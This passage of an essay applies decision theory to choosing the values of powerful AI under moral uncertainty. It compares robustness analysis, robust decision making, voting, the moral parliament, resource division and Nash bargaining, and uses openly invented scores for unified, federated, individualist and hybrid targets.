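An estimate of equal credences depends on how one divides the moral views. Splitting view A into two columns and weighting all five columns equally gives a robustness, at a required score of 45, of 0.41 for Unified, 0.25 for Federated and 0 for Individualist. Splitting view C instead gives 0, 0.23 and 0.31. Each target can therefore rank first, as in section 4, where the same splits changed the equally weighted average.

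It is also unclear what a moral credence would estimate. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of a forecast that the sea will rise by 1 centimetre per decade, which can be close to the actual change or far from it. If exactly one of the four moral views is correct, the credences that match the truth are 1 for that view and 0 for the others. These are always at *h* = 1, the greatest possible distance from equal credences. If view D is correct, Federated scores 15, below the required score of 30, despite its robustness of 0.61 at that requirement.

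It is more useful to interpret the error as the distance between the builders' present credences and those they would have after more thought, or those that other reasonable people have now. Robustness then measures how far people can disagree, or change their minds, and still find a target acceptable on average. This could help a group whose members are all unsure but lean towards different views, though it would do little for people who are certain of one view.

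Builders still have to decide what counts as a large change in credences. The calculations so far let all the misplaced weight move to a single view. Regan and colleagues instead let each probability be wrong by up to the same fraction of itself, as long as the total stays at 1. Applying that rule to the equal credences gives different results:

| Required score | Unified | Federated | Individualist |
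|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.18 | **0.47** | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.88 | **1.50** | 0.62 |

Federated now ranks first at 30 as well as at 45, because this rule limits how quickly weight can build up on view D. Robustness can exceed 1 because a credence of 0.25 can more than double. Regan and colleagues also allow for errors in the scores. If only the scores could be wrong, each by up to the same fraction, robustness would be 1 − *r*/mean. The ranking would then match the one under expected value for any requirement that all three targets could meet on the best estimate.

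None of these rules depends on how similar the moral views are. Moving a tenth of the weight from view C to view B counts the same as moving it from C to D, although B and C are both about how people want to live and D is mostly about other beings. Builders could measure the distance between two views by how much their scores for the targets differ. By that measure, A and C are far apart, since they differ by 75 points on both Unified and Individualist. But the distances would change with the list of targets. Adding the AI from section 5 that is devoted to animals, future people and digital minds would move view D further from the other three, even though nobody's moral beliefs had changed.

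## Testing and redesigning the targets with robust decision making

Expected value, minimax regret and info-gap analysis all rank a fixed list of options, while robust decision making (RDM) uses the options' weaknesses to design better ones. Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out the method for RAND in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. They ask what people can do now to serve their long-term interests, rather than what the distant future will be like.

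The method is a cycle:

1. Frame the decision. The people involved list their options, their goals and whatever they are unsure about. Analysts then connect these, usually in a computer model.
2. Simulate many futures. The analysts run each option through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, without saying which is the most likely.
3. Find the conditions of failure. They search the results for a short description of the futures in which an option misses its goals.
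4. Redesign the options to deal with those conditions.
5. Repeat, looking for futures that would defeat the new design.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) illustrates the method with an early example, a study of climate policy by David Robalino and Robert Lempert. The study compared a carbon tax, subsidies for low-carbon technology, and both together. Robalino and Lempert modelled an economy of many producers who chose their own energy technology and could learn from one another. They tested the policies under 1,611 combinations of assumptions, all of which fitted past economic data but implied mid-century emissions that differed by up to a factor of ten.

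The tax alone did best if climate damage was low and clean technology spread easily, but only by a little. Otherwise the combination did best, sometimes by a lot. Robalino and Lempert then had an algorithm search for futures that would contradict these conclusions, and it found none.

### Finding where each target fails

In the running example, the uncertain quantities are the credences in views A to D, written *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Federated has a higher expected value than Unified when

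45*b* + 30*c* > 40*a* + 15*d*,

and a higher expected value than Individualist when

40*a* + 35*b* > 40*c* + 5*d*.

Each number is the difference between two scores, so the 45 is Federated's 85 under view B minus Unified's 40. With credences of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, the two sides of the first inequality are 19.5 and 15, so Federated is ahead. Moving 0.1 of credence from view B to view A changes them to 15 and 19, which puts Unified ahead. Two builders with different credences can still agree on a target if their credences satisfy the same inequalities.

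If every combination of credences counts equally, Federated has the highest expected value in 37% of them, Unified in 35% and Individualist in 27%. Knowing when a target fails is more useful than knowing these shares. If the builders require an average score of 45, Federated fails when the credence in view D is too high. It always meets the requirement if that credence is 0.25 or less, and never does if it is above 0.57. Unified fails when the credence in view A is too low. It always meets the requirement if that credence is at least 0.27, and never does if it is below 0.08.

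A simpler test avoids credences and counts the views under which a target scores well enough:

| | Views with a score of at least 25 | Views with a score of at least 50 |
|---|---|---|
| **Unified** | **4** | 1 |
| **Federated** | 3 | **3** |
| **Individualist** | 2 | 2 |

Which target wins depends on the threshold, as it did in the info-gap analysis. The count is also crude because it ignores how far a score exceeds the threshold. Unified exactly meets the lower threshold under view C with a score of 25, and this counts the same as its 100 under view A.

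Trying many credences doesn't solve the problem of comparing points between views. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) makes this criticism of an economic benchmark that adds up eleven measures, such as inequality and unmet need, with randomly varied weights. A measure that ranges widely dominates one that hardly varies, even if their weights are equal on average. In the running example, view A outweighs view D in the same way. The paper recommends comparing policies by dominance and by minimax regret, and asking people to deliberate about the weights. Where rights are at stake, it recommends first discarding any outcome that violates them.

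### The hybrid target

The federated target scores lowest under view D, at 15, and its regret is largest under views A and C, at 40 points. A redesign should therefore protect beings that have no say, limit how badly communities can go wrong, and give dissatisfied members a way out. The *hybrid target* is a federation with universal minimum protections and a right to leave. A monastery could still have AI that served its way of life, but the AI could not help the monastery torment digital minds or keep a novice from leaving.

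The hybrid's scores are as invented as the others:

| | A | B | C | D | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unified** | 100 | 40 | 25 | 30 | 25 | 70 |
| **Federated** | 60 | 85 | 55 | 15 | 15 | 40 |
| **Individualist** | 20 | 50 | 95 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| **Hybrid** | 65 | 80 | 65 | 28 | **28** | **35** |

The hybrid's worst score is higher than any other target's and its largest regret is smaller, although it is not the best target under any view. It resembles drug A in Jackson's medical case in this respect. With equal credences, the hybrid averages 59.5 and Federated averages 53.75. The hybrid has the highest expected value in about 56% of all credence combinations, while Federated's share drops from 37% to 5%.

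Anyone can invent a target with good scores, so this is not evidence that a hybrid would work. Asking how wrong the scores could be is more informative. The hybrid beats Federated on largest regret only if it scores above 60 under view A (5 points to spare), above 45 under view B (35 to spare) and above 55 under view C (10 to spare). To keep the highest worst score, it also needs more than 25 under view D, where it has only 3 points to spare.

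The score under view A assumes that the minimum protections capture part of the correct account of what is good. The score would be too high if that account required much more than protection from harm, such as creating as much happiness as possible. The protections could also contain a moral mistake, which would apply everywhere.

Under view B, the danger is that the protections would gradually destroy communities. A monastery might not survive if every novice could leave at any time with a share of its wealth. Courts might also interpret the protections more and more broadly, until judges decided how parents raised their children and whom a religion could ordain. The result would be close to a unified target, which scores 40 under this view.

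The hybrid's score under view C depends on whether people could overcome the obstacles to leaving described in section 3. If they had the right to leave but could not use it, the score would fall to about Federated's 55 and the hybrid would lose its advantage on regret.

A right to leave doesn't help a chicken, and a digital mind might be unable to use it. The hybrid's score under view D therefore depends on the minimum protections and how well they work. If communities agreed to protect only humans, the hybrid would score about 15, like Federated. Its largest regret would still be 35, but its worst score would be lower than Unified's or Individualist's.

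Stricter enforcement could raise the hybrid's score under D, but it would also make the enforcer more tempting to seize, which could sharply lower the hybrid's score under failure E from section 4, in which the central process fails. If the table included E, the hybrid would need to score above 5 in that column to beat Federated on regret and above 20 to keep the highest worst score. Records of religious communities and federal states might help estimate the scores under B and C, but no past society has had to police the treatment of digital minds.

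A second round of the cycle would try to fix these faults, perhaps by paying people's moving costs or dividing the enforcer's powers. The simulation is difficult because, while Robalino and Lempert could test their model against fifty years of economic data, nobody has a comparable model of communities with extremely powerful AI. For value targets, RDM can currently show what follows from people's assumptions, but not which assumptions are realistic.

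### Designing for several worldviews

The closest precedent for this use of RDM is Lempert and Turner's (2020) *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, a stylised study of how to manage a lake. Lempert and Turner found solutions separately for three worldviews, then judged each set from the standpoint of the other two. They used the resulting "utopia–dystopia matrix" to look for strategies that people with each worldview could support for their own reasons.

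The table of value targets is similar. Unified, Federated and Individualist are the best of the original targets under views A, B and C respectively, and their other scores show how people with different views would rate them. But view D has no target of its own. Under Lempert and Turner's procedure, the builders would first design the best target they could for animals, future people and digital minds, then see which parts supporters of the other views could accept. The hybrid started from a federation instead, so it may have missed better options.

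### Separating moral from factual disagreement

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have built JUSTICE, a climate and economic model that treats moral and factual uncertainty separately. In *Normatively Robust Mitigation Policy to Equitably Distribute the Remaining Carbon Budget*, Biswas, Zatarain Salazar and Kwakkel (2025) combine three principles of justice. A limitarian principle caps total emissions so that warming stays below 2°C, while utilitarian and prioritarian principles give two ways to divide the remaining emissions between countries and generations. In their slides, Biswas and colleagues select the policies with the smallest maximum regret. The division of emissions between regions depended on the principle of justice but hardly changed with the forecast for population and the economy.

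In *Normative Uncertainty Dominates Near-Term Mitigation Policy Decisions in Integrated Assessment Models*, Biswas, Zatarain Salazar and Kwakkel (2026) measured how much each kind of uncertainty affects how far emissions should fall. For 2050, normative uncertainty explained more than half of the variance, followed by uncertainty about society and the economy, then uncertainty about the climate's response. Deep uncertainty became more important towards the end of the century. The prioritarian version required deeper cuts than the utilitarian one under every forecast, and placed more of the burden on rich regions.

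*Decision-Making under Normative Uncertainty* (Zatarain Salazar, Biswas and Kwakkel, 2026) gives a practical reason for the separation. When a negotiation is stuck, the parties need to know whether more scientific evidence could help or whether they have to discuss what matters most. The same applies to value targets. Two people might disagree about Federated because they disagree about a question of fact, such as whether good moral ideas will spread between communities. Or they might disagree about whether self-rule is valuable in itself. A single score of 60 or 85 doesn't show which kind of disagreement they have.

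The finding that moral disagreement explains over half of the variance does not apply to AI, because it depends on which principles and forecasts the researchers included. A wider range of either would change the proportions.

A version of JUSTICE that uses reinforcement learning treats low temperatures and high economic output as separate goals instead of combining them into one score. In *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Biswas, Osika and colleagues (2025) had twelve simulated regions choose their emission cuts and savings each year from 2015 to 2300. Training produced 22 policies, none of which was better than another on both goals. Among the policies the researchers examined closely, one compromise policy had the lowest average inequality in emissions, even though equality was not one of the goals.

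The compromise also did slightly better on both goals than the policy from the established model RICE50+, but the comparison is rough because the two models represent the climate differently. A more serious limitation is that all twelve regions receive the same reward and therefore cooperate, whereas a federation has to deal with communities whose different value targets give them different goals.

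### Small sets of policies

RDM may leave the builders with several reasonable designs. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, show that a small set of policies can sometimes cover a wide range of views about fairness. They use the *generalised mean* of people's rewards *x*₁ to *x*ₙ,

*M*ₚ = [(*x*₁ᵖ + … + *x*ₙᵖ) / *n*]^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average, which a utilitarian would maximise. Lower values of *p* give more weight to people who are badly off. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, only the worst-off person counts.

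Their algorithm starts with a very low *p* and finds the best policy for it. It then raises *p* until that policy can no longer guarantee a required fraction of the best possible result, and finds the best policy for the new *p*. It repeats this until *p* reaches 1. The number of policies needed grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest possible rewards, though it also rises as the required fraction approaches 1.

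Kim and colleagues tried this on simulated disaster aid for twelve groups of neighbourhoods, and on health workers' calls to mothers in a programme in India. The table gives the fraction of the best possible result that the set achieves at its weakest value of *p*:

| Policies in the set | Disaster aid | Health calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.706 | 0.924 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.982 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.982 |
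| 5 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| 7 | – | 1.000 |

Seven health policies picked at random reached only 0.667. In a third test, with a simulated taxi, ten policies reached 0.99. No set in the three tests needed more than ten.

The same calculation works on the running example, with the four moral views in place of the people. For every *p*, Unified alone achieves at least about 90% of the best result among the original three targets, and Unified and Federated together achieve all of it, so Individualist is never needed. If the hybrid is added, its invented scores make it the best target for every *p*.

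A short list like this could make public debate manageable. But someone still has to choose one policy from it, and the list covers only disagreement about how much priority the worst-off should get. It leaves out the views of people who reject the scores or who think some acts are wrong whatever their results.

### A rival to expected value or a practical aid

RDM's developers sometimes present it as a way to explore a decision while leaving the choice to the people responsible. But they also recommend robust satisficing, as Ben-Haim does. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robust satisficing is a principle of rational choice, and so a rival to maximising expected value, or a practical technique that tends to produce good decisions.

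A practical technique needs a record of success, and RDM is too new to have one for decisions whose effects last for centuries. Researchers have so far studied how people use and perceive its tools. Evidence that older methods fail does not show that RDM works better than other new methods. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that the case for robust satisficing in long-term policy has to rest mainly on its plausibility as a principle.

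The main argument for the principle is that the option with the highest expected value under someone's best-guess probabilities may be disastrous under other probabilities that fit the evidence equally well. Relying on the most pessimistic probabilities instead would make the choice depend on one extreme guess. It seems better to ask how much of the range of reasonable probabilities supports an option.

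But "how much" requires measuring the range, which may reintroduce probabilities. If the builders treat every combination of credences in the running example as equally likely, their average credence in each view is 0.25. They could then calculate expected values with those credences, and robust satisficing would have no advantage.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply. If the evidence is too vague to support exact probabilities, none of the combinations is correct, so a measure of the range is not a probability that any of them is correct. They are unsure how convincing this reply is, and it fails when people count possible states of the world, since exactly one of those is true. Counting the moral views a target satisfies has the same weakness if exactly one view is correct. The count ranks targets the same way as an expected value calculation that gives each view equal credence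 and treats every adequate score as 1 and every other score as 0.

They also ask why people should count the cases in which an option is good enough rather than those in which it is best. One reason is that similar options can split the cases in which they are best. If the builders replaced Federated with two slightly different versions that each took half of its 37% share, Unified would come first. Counting the cases in which a target averages at least 45 avoids this, because both versions could pass in the same cases.

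This protection depends on a fixed threshold. RDM studies often require low regret instead, and adding an option can then reverse the choice, as it did in section 6. Lempert and colleagues defend regret by arguing that decision-makers do not want their choice to look foolish beside the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think avoiding such reversals matters more. They add that a runaway greenhouse effect would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, so its badness cannot be a matter of regret.

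They reach no firm verdict, and they deliberately set aside robustness across different values, which a value target needs. The case for RDM is stronger as an aid to maximising expected value than as a rival to it. Someone who maximises expected value can use the two inequalities to see which credences are worth arguing about, and can redesign a target without accepting any rule about thresholds. A builder could also require targets to be good enough across most credences, then use another rule to choose among those that pass.

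### Uncertainty about the decision rule

With equal credences, expected value favours Federated among the original three targets, while maximin favours Unified. Builders who are unsure which rule is right need a further rule for choosing between them, and they may be unsure about that one too. Some philosophers think this regress makes it pointless to look for a right response to moral uncertainty. Christian Tarsney argues that the regress can stop early, because a decision is justified if the person has done their best to respond to their uncertainty.

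The economist Philip Trammell has proved that under certain conditions the regress leads to a definite answer. Suppose the builders have a credence of 0.5 in expected value and 0.5 in a cautious rule, which scores a target halfway between its average and its worst result. They apply both rules to the scores under the four views, then to the two results, and so on:

| Round | Unified, expected value | Unified, cautious rule | Federated, expected value | Federated, cautious rule |
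|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.75 | 36.88 | 53.75 | 34.38 |
| 2 | 42.81 | 39.84 | 44.06 | 39.22 |
| 3 | 41.33 | 40.59 | 41.64 | 40.43 |
| Limit | 40.83 | 40.83 | 40.83 | 40.83 |

The two rules get closer in every round, and here Unified and Federated are exactly tied in the limit. No finite number of rounds would show this, because Federated is always slightly ahead under expected value and Unified is always slightly ahead under the cautious rule. With a little more credence in the cautious rule, Unified would win. The hybrid beats both, with a limit of 49.

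The proof assumes that the builders consider a finite number of rules, that each rule gives every option a score, and that small changes in the inputs never make a rule's scores jump. It also assumes that the same rule is correct in every round, and that when the results for an option differ, its final score lies strictly between the highest and the lowest. All the rules must use the same scale, so the theorem does not solve the problem of comparing moral views.

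Maximin breaks the requirement about the final score because it always uses the lowest result. Trammell calls such rules stubborn and shows that even a small credence in one can determine the final score. If the builders have a 1% credence in maximin in every round and 99% in expected value, each target's score falls towards its worst result, and Unified beats Federated. If they also give some credence to the opposite rule, which uses only the best result, the scores never converge, and Unified's could be anywhere from 25 to 100 and Federated's from 15 to 85.

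## Choosing by voting, bargaining or division among moral views

Most of the rules so far need a way to compare points under one moral view with points under another. Another approach is to treat the views as parties who can vote, bargain or each take a share of the resources.

### Voting by rank

The simplest vote uses only the order in which each view ranks the targets. In the *Borda count*, a target gets one point for every other target that a view ranks below it, and the builder weights each view's points by the credence in that view. MacAskill and colleagues recommend this method for moral theories that rank options but don't specify how much better one is than another.

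| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unified** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| **Federated** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| **Individualist** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

With equal credences, all three targets tie, and a vote between any two of them also ties, with two views on each side. We therefore can't choose a target from the rankings alone in this case. Slightly more credence in view A would make Unified win, slightly more in B would make Federated win, and slightly more in C would make Individualist win.

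An advantage of the Borda count is that it can include the rights-based view from section 4, which ranks Individualist first, Federated second and Unified third but gives no scores. If that view joins the other four with equal credence, Individualist wins with 6 points to Federated's 5 and Unified's 4.

The disadvantage is that small gaps count as much as large ones. Swapping the two debatable scores under view D, which are only five points apart, would make Federated win the original vote. The result also depends on which options are listed. Adding the hybrid target, which comes second under every view, gives the hybrid 8 points, Unified 6, and the other two 5 each. The hybrid wins, and Unified moves ahead of the two targets it had tied with.

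### The moral parliament

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to the credence in it. Newberry and Ord (2021) describe how this might work in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. The parliamentary version of coherent extrapolated volition borrows the idea, but its delegates represent people.

As in section 2, the delegates negotiate as if a lottery will settle the matter, so even a majority has a reason to compromise. In this lottery, each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. But no lottery is held, and the option with the most votes wins. Real politicians would soon notice this, but the builder can stipulate that imaginary delegates never do.

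In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to a view that counts only human welfare, 30% to one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to one that forbids pork. Her most probable view favours the pie, which she would enjoy most. The linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

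They can only say "probably" because they give no formula for how the delegates bargain. They admit that specifying the parliament fully may be about as hard as designing an ideal government. Its votes can also form a cycle, in which majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

### Giving each view a share

In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd describes a model in which each moral view has a representative who owns a share of the resources in proportion to the credence in that view. The representatives can spend their shares as they like or make contracts with one another.

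Lloyd's example is a banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has a credence of 0.6 in a view that favours global health charities and 0.4 in one that favours future generations, so she gives 60% to the first cause and 40% to the second. Maximising expected value would rarely lead to such a split. Suppose that, on each view, a dollar does five times as much good going to the favoured cause as to the other. If *h* is the percentage going to health, the expected value is 260 + 0.8*h*, which is highest when she gives everything to health.

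Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) develop a similar theory in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. They point out that large donors already divide money in roughly this way. For example, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has allocated its funds among several "worldviews".

In the running example with equal credences, each representative controls a quarter of the resources. The representatives for views A and D choose Unified, B's chooses Federated and C's chooses Individualist. The result is 50% Unified, 25% Federated and 25% Individualist. If each target's value is proportional to its share, this split scores 70, 53.75, 50 and 23.75 under views A to D. The regret-minimising split in section 6 also gave Unified about half, but Federated only 7%.

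No other mix of these three targets would raise every view's score. Suppose Unified's share rises by *x* and Federated's by *y*, with Individualist's share making up the difference. The scores under the first three views then change as follows:

- View A: 80*x* + 40*y*
- View B: −10*x* + 35*y*
- View C: −70*x* − 40*y*

If none of these changes is negative, adding the first and third shows that *x* cannot be negative. The second then shows that *y* cannot be negative, and the third shows that both must be zero. The representatives therefore have nothing to trade until someone offers them a better option.

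### Gains from trade

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes two colleagues who disagree about gun control. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a charity that opposes it, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to one that supports it. The donations would roughly cancel out. Both colleagues like Oxfam, so they agree to give it the whole $2,000 instead, which each considers a better result. Ord defines *moral trade* as an exchange made possible by differences in people's moral views.

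Kaczmarek and colleagues apply the same reasoning to one person's doubts. In their example, Jane is unsure whether creating happy people is good or creating anyone is wrong. If she divided her savings between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, she would achieve nothing by the standards of either view. Malaria nets are good on both views, though not the best option on either, so the representatives of the two views agree to spend everything on nets.

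The hybrid target can play the same role as the nets. The representatives for B, C and D would gladly replace the split with the hybrid alone, but A's would refuse, because the score under view A would fall from 70 to 65. Keeping some of the resources under Unified solves this:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each view spends its quarter** | 70 | 53.75 | 50 | 23.75 |
| **100% hybrid** | 65 | 80 | 65 | 28 |
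| **80% hybrid, 20% Unified** | 72 | 72 | 57 | 28.4 |

All four representatives prefer the last row to the first. Those for B and C give up their separate shares, and those for A and D let Unified's share fall from 50% to 20%. Everyone gains because the hybrid is a fairly good second choice under every view. The hybrid's scores are invented, but some mix of the hybrid and Unified would still suit all four as long as the hybrid scored above 52 under view A.

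View D gains little from any of this, because none of the targets was designed for it. Suppose the builders add the target from section 5 devoted to animals, future people and digital minds, which scores 20, 40, 25 and 90. D's representative would spend a quarter of the resources on it, and the scores from spending separately would become 50, 53.75, 50 and 38.75. All four representatives would then prefer a mix of 80% hybrid and 20% new target to spending separately, because the mix scores 56, 72, 57 and 40.4.

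In section 6, adding a similar new target changed the winner to Unified, even though nobody used the new target. Here the new target receives a fifth of the resources, and the score under view D is 12 points higher than in the earlier trade. This seems a much more sensible response to learning that someone could build a target that served these beings well.

### Choosing between possible agreements

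A mix of Unified and the hybrid is better under all four views than spending separately if Unified gets between about 14% and 37.5% of the resources. A's representative wants Unified's share near the top of that range, while C's wants it near the bottom. The parties need a rule for choosing between such agreements, and the best-known one comes from the mathematician John Nash.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply Nash's rule to moral views. It starts from a *disagreement point*, which stands for what happens if the parties fail to agree. If that outcome scores *d*ⱼ under view *j*, the rule considers only options that score at least *d*ⱼ under every view, and selects the one that maximises

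Π (*c*ⱼ(*a*) − *d*ⱼ)^*p*ⱼ,

where *p*ⱼ is the credence in view *j*, *c*ⱼ(*a*) is option *a*'s score under it, and Π means that the terms for all the views are multiplied together. Multiplying the gains favours balanced agreements. With two equally probable views, gains of 5 and 5 beat gains of 2 and 8, because 25 is more than 16.

If, without an agreement, a quarter of the resources is used as each view recommends, Nash's rule gives about 25% of the resources to Unified and 75% to the hybrid. The resulting scores are about 74, 70, 55 and 28.

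The rule needs no exchange rate between views. Multiplying every score under view D by a million would multiply the result for every option by the same factor, so the choice would not change. This makes it hard for an improbable view to determine the choice just because its stakes are enormous, although Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that this can still happen with some disagreement points. Ignoring the scale of each view's scores is a weakness, however, if comparisons between views are meaningful. Someone who became convinced that suffering matters a hundred times as much as they had thought, compared with everything else, might expect this to affect the choice. Lloyd replies that such comparisons between moral theories are probably impossible.

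#### The disagreement point

When people bargain, there is usually a fact about what will happen if the talks fail, but when the bargainers are imaginary representatives of moral views, that fallback has to be stipulated. As possible fallbacks, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a lottery that lets one view decide everything, a point that combines the worst available score under each view, and the result of doing nothing.

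The starting point can change the shares substantially. With only the three original targets, starting from either the lottery or separate spending leaves the shares at 50%, 25% and 25%. With the same scores and credences, starting from the worst scores (20, 40, 25 and 15) gives Unified about 37%, Federated 47% and Individualist 16%.

An unwanted option can also move the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a philanthropist who receives a proposal to inject rats with random chemicals for migraine research. Nobody would fund it, but it could lower the worst available score for a view that cares about animals, and so affect the choice among the serious proposals. They suggest leaving dominated options out when setting the disagreement point.

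#### Grouping decisions

The results of Nash's rule can also depend on whether the parties settle several questions together or separately. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny finds utilitarianism and common-sense morality equally plausible. She has to choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to preventing human extinction or to helping homeless people. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one person and much more strongly favours preventing extinction. Common-sense morality slightly favours helping the homeless and much more strongly opposes the killing.

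If the two views bargain over both questions at once, Jenny lets the two people die and funds the prevention of extinction, which scores 9 out of 10 under each view. If they bargain over one question at a time, they can't trade a concession on one for a concession on the other, so the rule recommends tossing a coin for each, and the average score is 0 under both views.

Builders choosing a value target could likewise treat the protection of digital minds, the laws on family life and the use of distant galaxies as three decisions or one. If they were one decision, D's representative could give way on family life in return for stronger protection of digital minds. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that a person should consider together everything they are able to decide on now. This is reasonable and favours large packages, but only as far as the builders can understand what is in them. Lloyd's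 representatives can also make contracts about future choices, trading influence over one decision for influence over a later one.

#### Splits and lotteries

Another objection is that, if the average scores are the same, Nash's rule ranks dividing a budget no higher than the riskier option of using a lottery to decide where all of it goes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to divide their donations would be just as happy to toss a coin for the whole sum. In the running example, the rule would rate dividing the world 75–25 and holding a lottery with those odds for the whole world as equally good.

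Nash's rule also assumes that each view values a gamble at its average outcome, so it excludes the view in section 5 that values a gamble at its worst outcome. Lloyd therefore uses a different rule. Each representative ranks the possible agreements, and the chosen agreement is the one whose lowest position in any ranking is highest.

In their 2019 manuscript, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of the expected-value rule. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote a milder judgment from the paper as published in 2024, that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

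### Choices that cannot be divided

Splitting resources is sometimes the worst option. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a flooding mine with 10 giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking one shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns the rest. Partly blocking both shafts drowns all the animals, and doing nothing saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. The person deciding is undecided between a view that values the animals equally and one that values a canary at a quarter of a giraffe.

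Lloyd deals with such cases by giving each representative a lottery ticket instead of a share of the resources. The winner decides, but the representatives can make agreements before the draw. A fair lottery between the two shafts is worth 15 on average under the first view and 7.5 under the second. Doing nothing is worth 16 and 8 respectively, so both representatives agree to it.

If the builders can use only one value target for the whole world, the lottery gives Unified a 50% chance and the other two 25% each. If the hybrid is also available, Nash's rule gives the hybrid about a 75% chance and Unified about 25%. The representatives don't agree on a single target in either case.

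Choosing a value target by lottery may seem absurd. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss someone with a 10% credence that it is right to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others. A lottery weighted by credence would give a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three authors finds this plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

Under their alternative, the representatives bargain as if there will be a lottery, but the builders then choose the most probable option, much as in the moral parliament. The builders would choose Unified from the original three targets, or the hybrid if it were available. This avoids gambling but breaks the bargain, because A's representative accepted a high chance of the hybrid only in return for a 25% chance of Unified. Once the builders cancel the lottery, view A scores 65, less than the 70 it would have averaged without an agreement.

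### Threats and views that condemn compromise

A representative could try to win concessions through threats. For example, B's representative could threaten to spend its quarter on Unified, the worst of the three targets under view C, unless C's representative gave way. Carrying out the threat would lower the outcome's score by 7.5 points under view C and 11.25 points under view B. Kaczmarek and colleagues exclude such tactics by assuming that, if talks fail, each representative spends its share in the way that is best under its own moral view.

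This does not remove the bargaining power of a view that sincerely recommends something terrible. Suppose the builders have a 5% credence in a view whose favourite target scores −1,000 under every other view. Letting its representative spend 5% of the resources on that target would lower the score under each other view by more than 50 points, so the other representatives would concede a lot to prevent it. The fanatics in section 2 have the same kind of power. The builders could reconsider whether the view deserves a credence of 5%, but disliking the result would be a poor reason to lower it.

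On other views, the compromise itself is wrong. Someone who believes that nobody may govern people by values they have not accepted would still object if Unified had 20% of the world instead of 50%. Giving this view its own share of the resources wouldn't help, because the prohibition also applies to everyone else's share. Its representative could offer the others resources in return for dropping Unified, but that would treat an absolute prohibition as negotiable. Ord acknowledges that some moral theories cannot gain from moral trade. Builders who take such a theory seriously would have to either give it a veto, with the problems described in section 4, or overrule it.

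### Whether division favours divided targets

Lloyd's model gives each moral view a share to be used by that view's standards, just as an individualist target gives each person a share to use by their own. Supporters of a unified target could fairly object that the model assumes much of what is in dispute.

The original split may be biased against Unified even though it gives Unified half of the resources. Its score of 70 under view A assumes that value is proportional to resources, which is doubtful for the reasons in section 6. If half the resources produced only a quarter of Unified's value under view A, the split would score 45. A's representative would then accept the hybrid alone, which scores 65, and could no longer insist on a share for Unified. A representative whose view requires the whole world to be run in one way therefore has little bargaining power if the world will be divided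 when talks fail.

If the disagreement point were a lottery for the whole world, the average under view A would again be 70, because Unified would have a 50% chance of governing everything. But views that can do well with a small share, as view C perhaps can, would lose their advantage.

Kaczmarek and colleagues use shares when resources are divisible and lotteries when they are not. It is unclear whether a value target is divisible. Land and energy are, but a ban on creating minds that suffer may be worth much less if it covers only half the world. Builders who bargain between views should at least try both disagreement points and be suspicious of a result that holds under only one.

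### Views in one mind and people in a society

The same formula can describe a bargain between moral views in one person's mind and a bargain between people, but the shares in the first come from credences, while those in the second might come from the number of people who hold each view. If 10% of people held view A, 40% view B, 40% view C and 10% view D, dividing resources by population would give Unified 20% and the other two targets 40% each. A builder with equal credence in all four views would give Unified 50%.

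A builder can specify that imaginary representatives are honest, and they always keep their contracts, but real people can lie about their values, make threats or go back on an agreement. Ord describes two friends, Victoria and Paul, who agree that he will become a vegetarian if she gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. They trust each other enough to check only once a year. Communities with very powerful AI might not trust each other that much, and if one broke its word, the others might have no way to enforce the deal.

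Threats are also more dangerous between real groups, because nobody can exclude them by assumption. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that threats could destroy much of the future's value, or even make the future worse than nothing, if some groups carried them out.

Some evidence suggests that people like the compromises Nash's rule selects. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked American adults to choose between health proposals that affected three equally large groups. One proposal might save the groups $1, $101 and $101 per medical visit, while another saved each of them $51. The first has the larger total, but Nash's rule favors the second because it has the larger product. When the total and the product favored different proposals, participants chose the larger product 54% of the time without charts and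 at least 67% of the time with them. They chose the larger total no more than 18% of the time.

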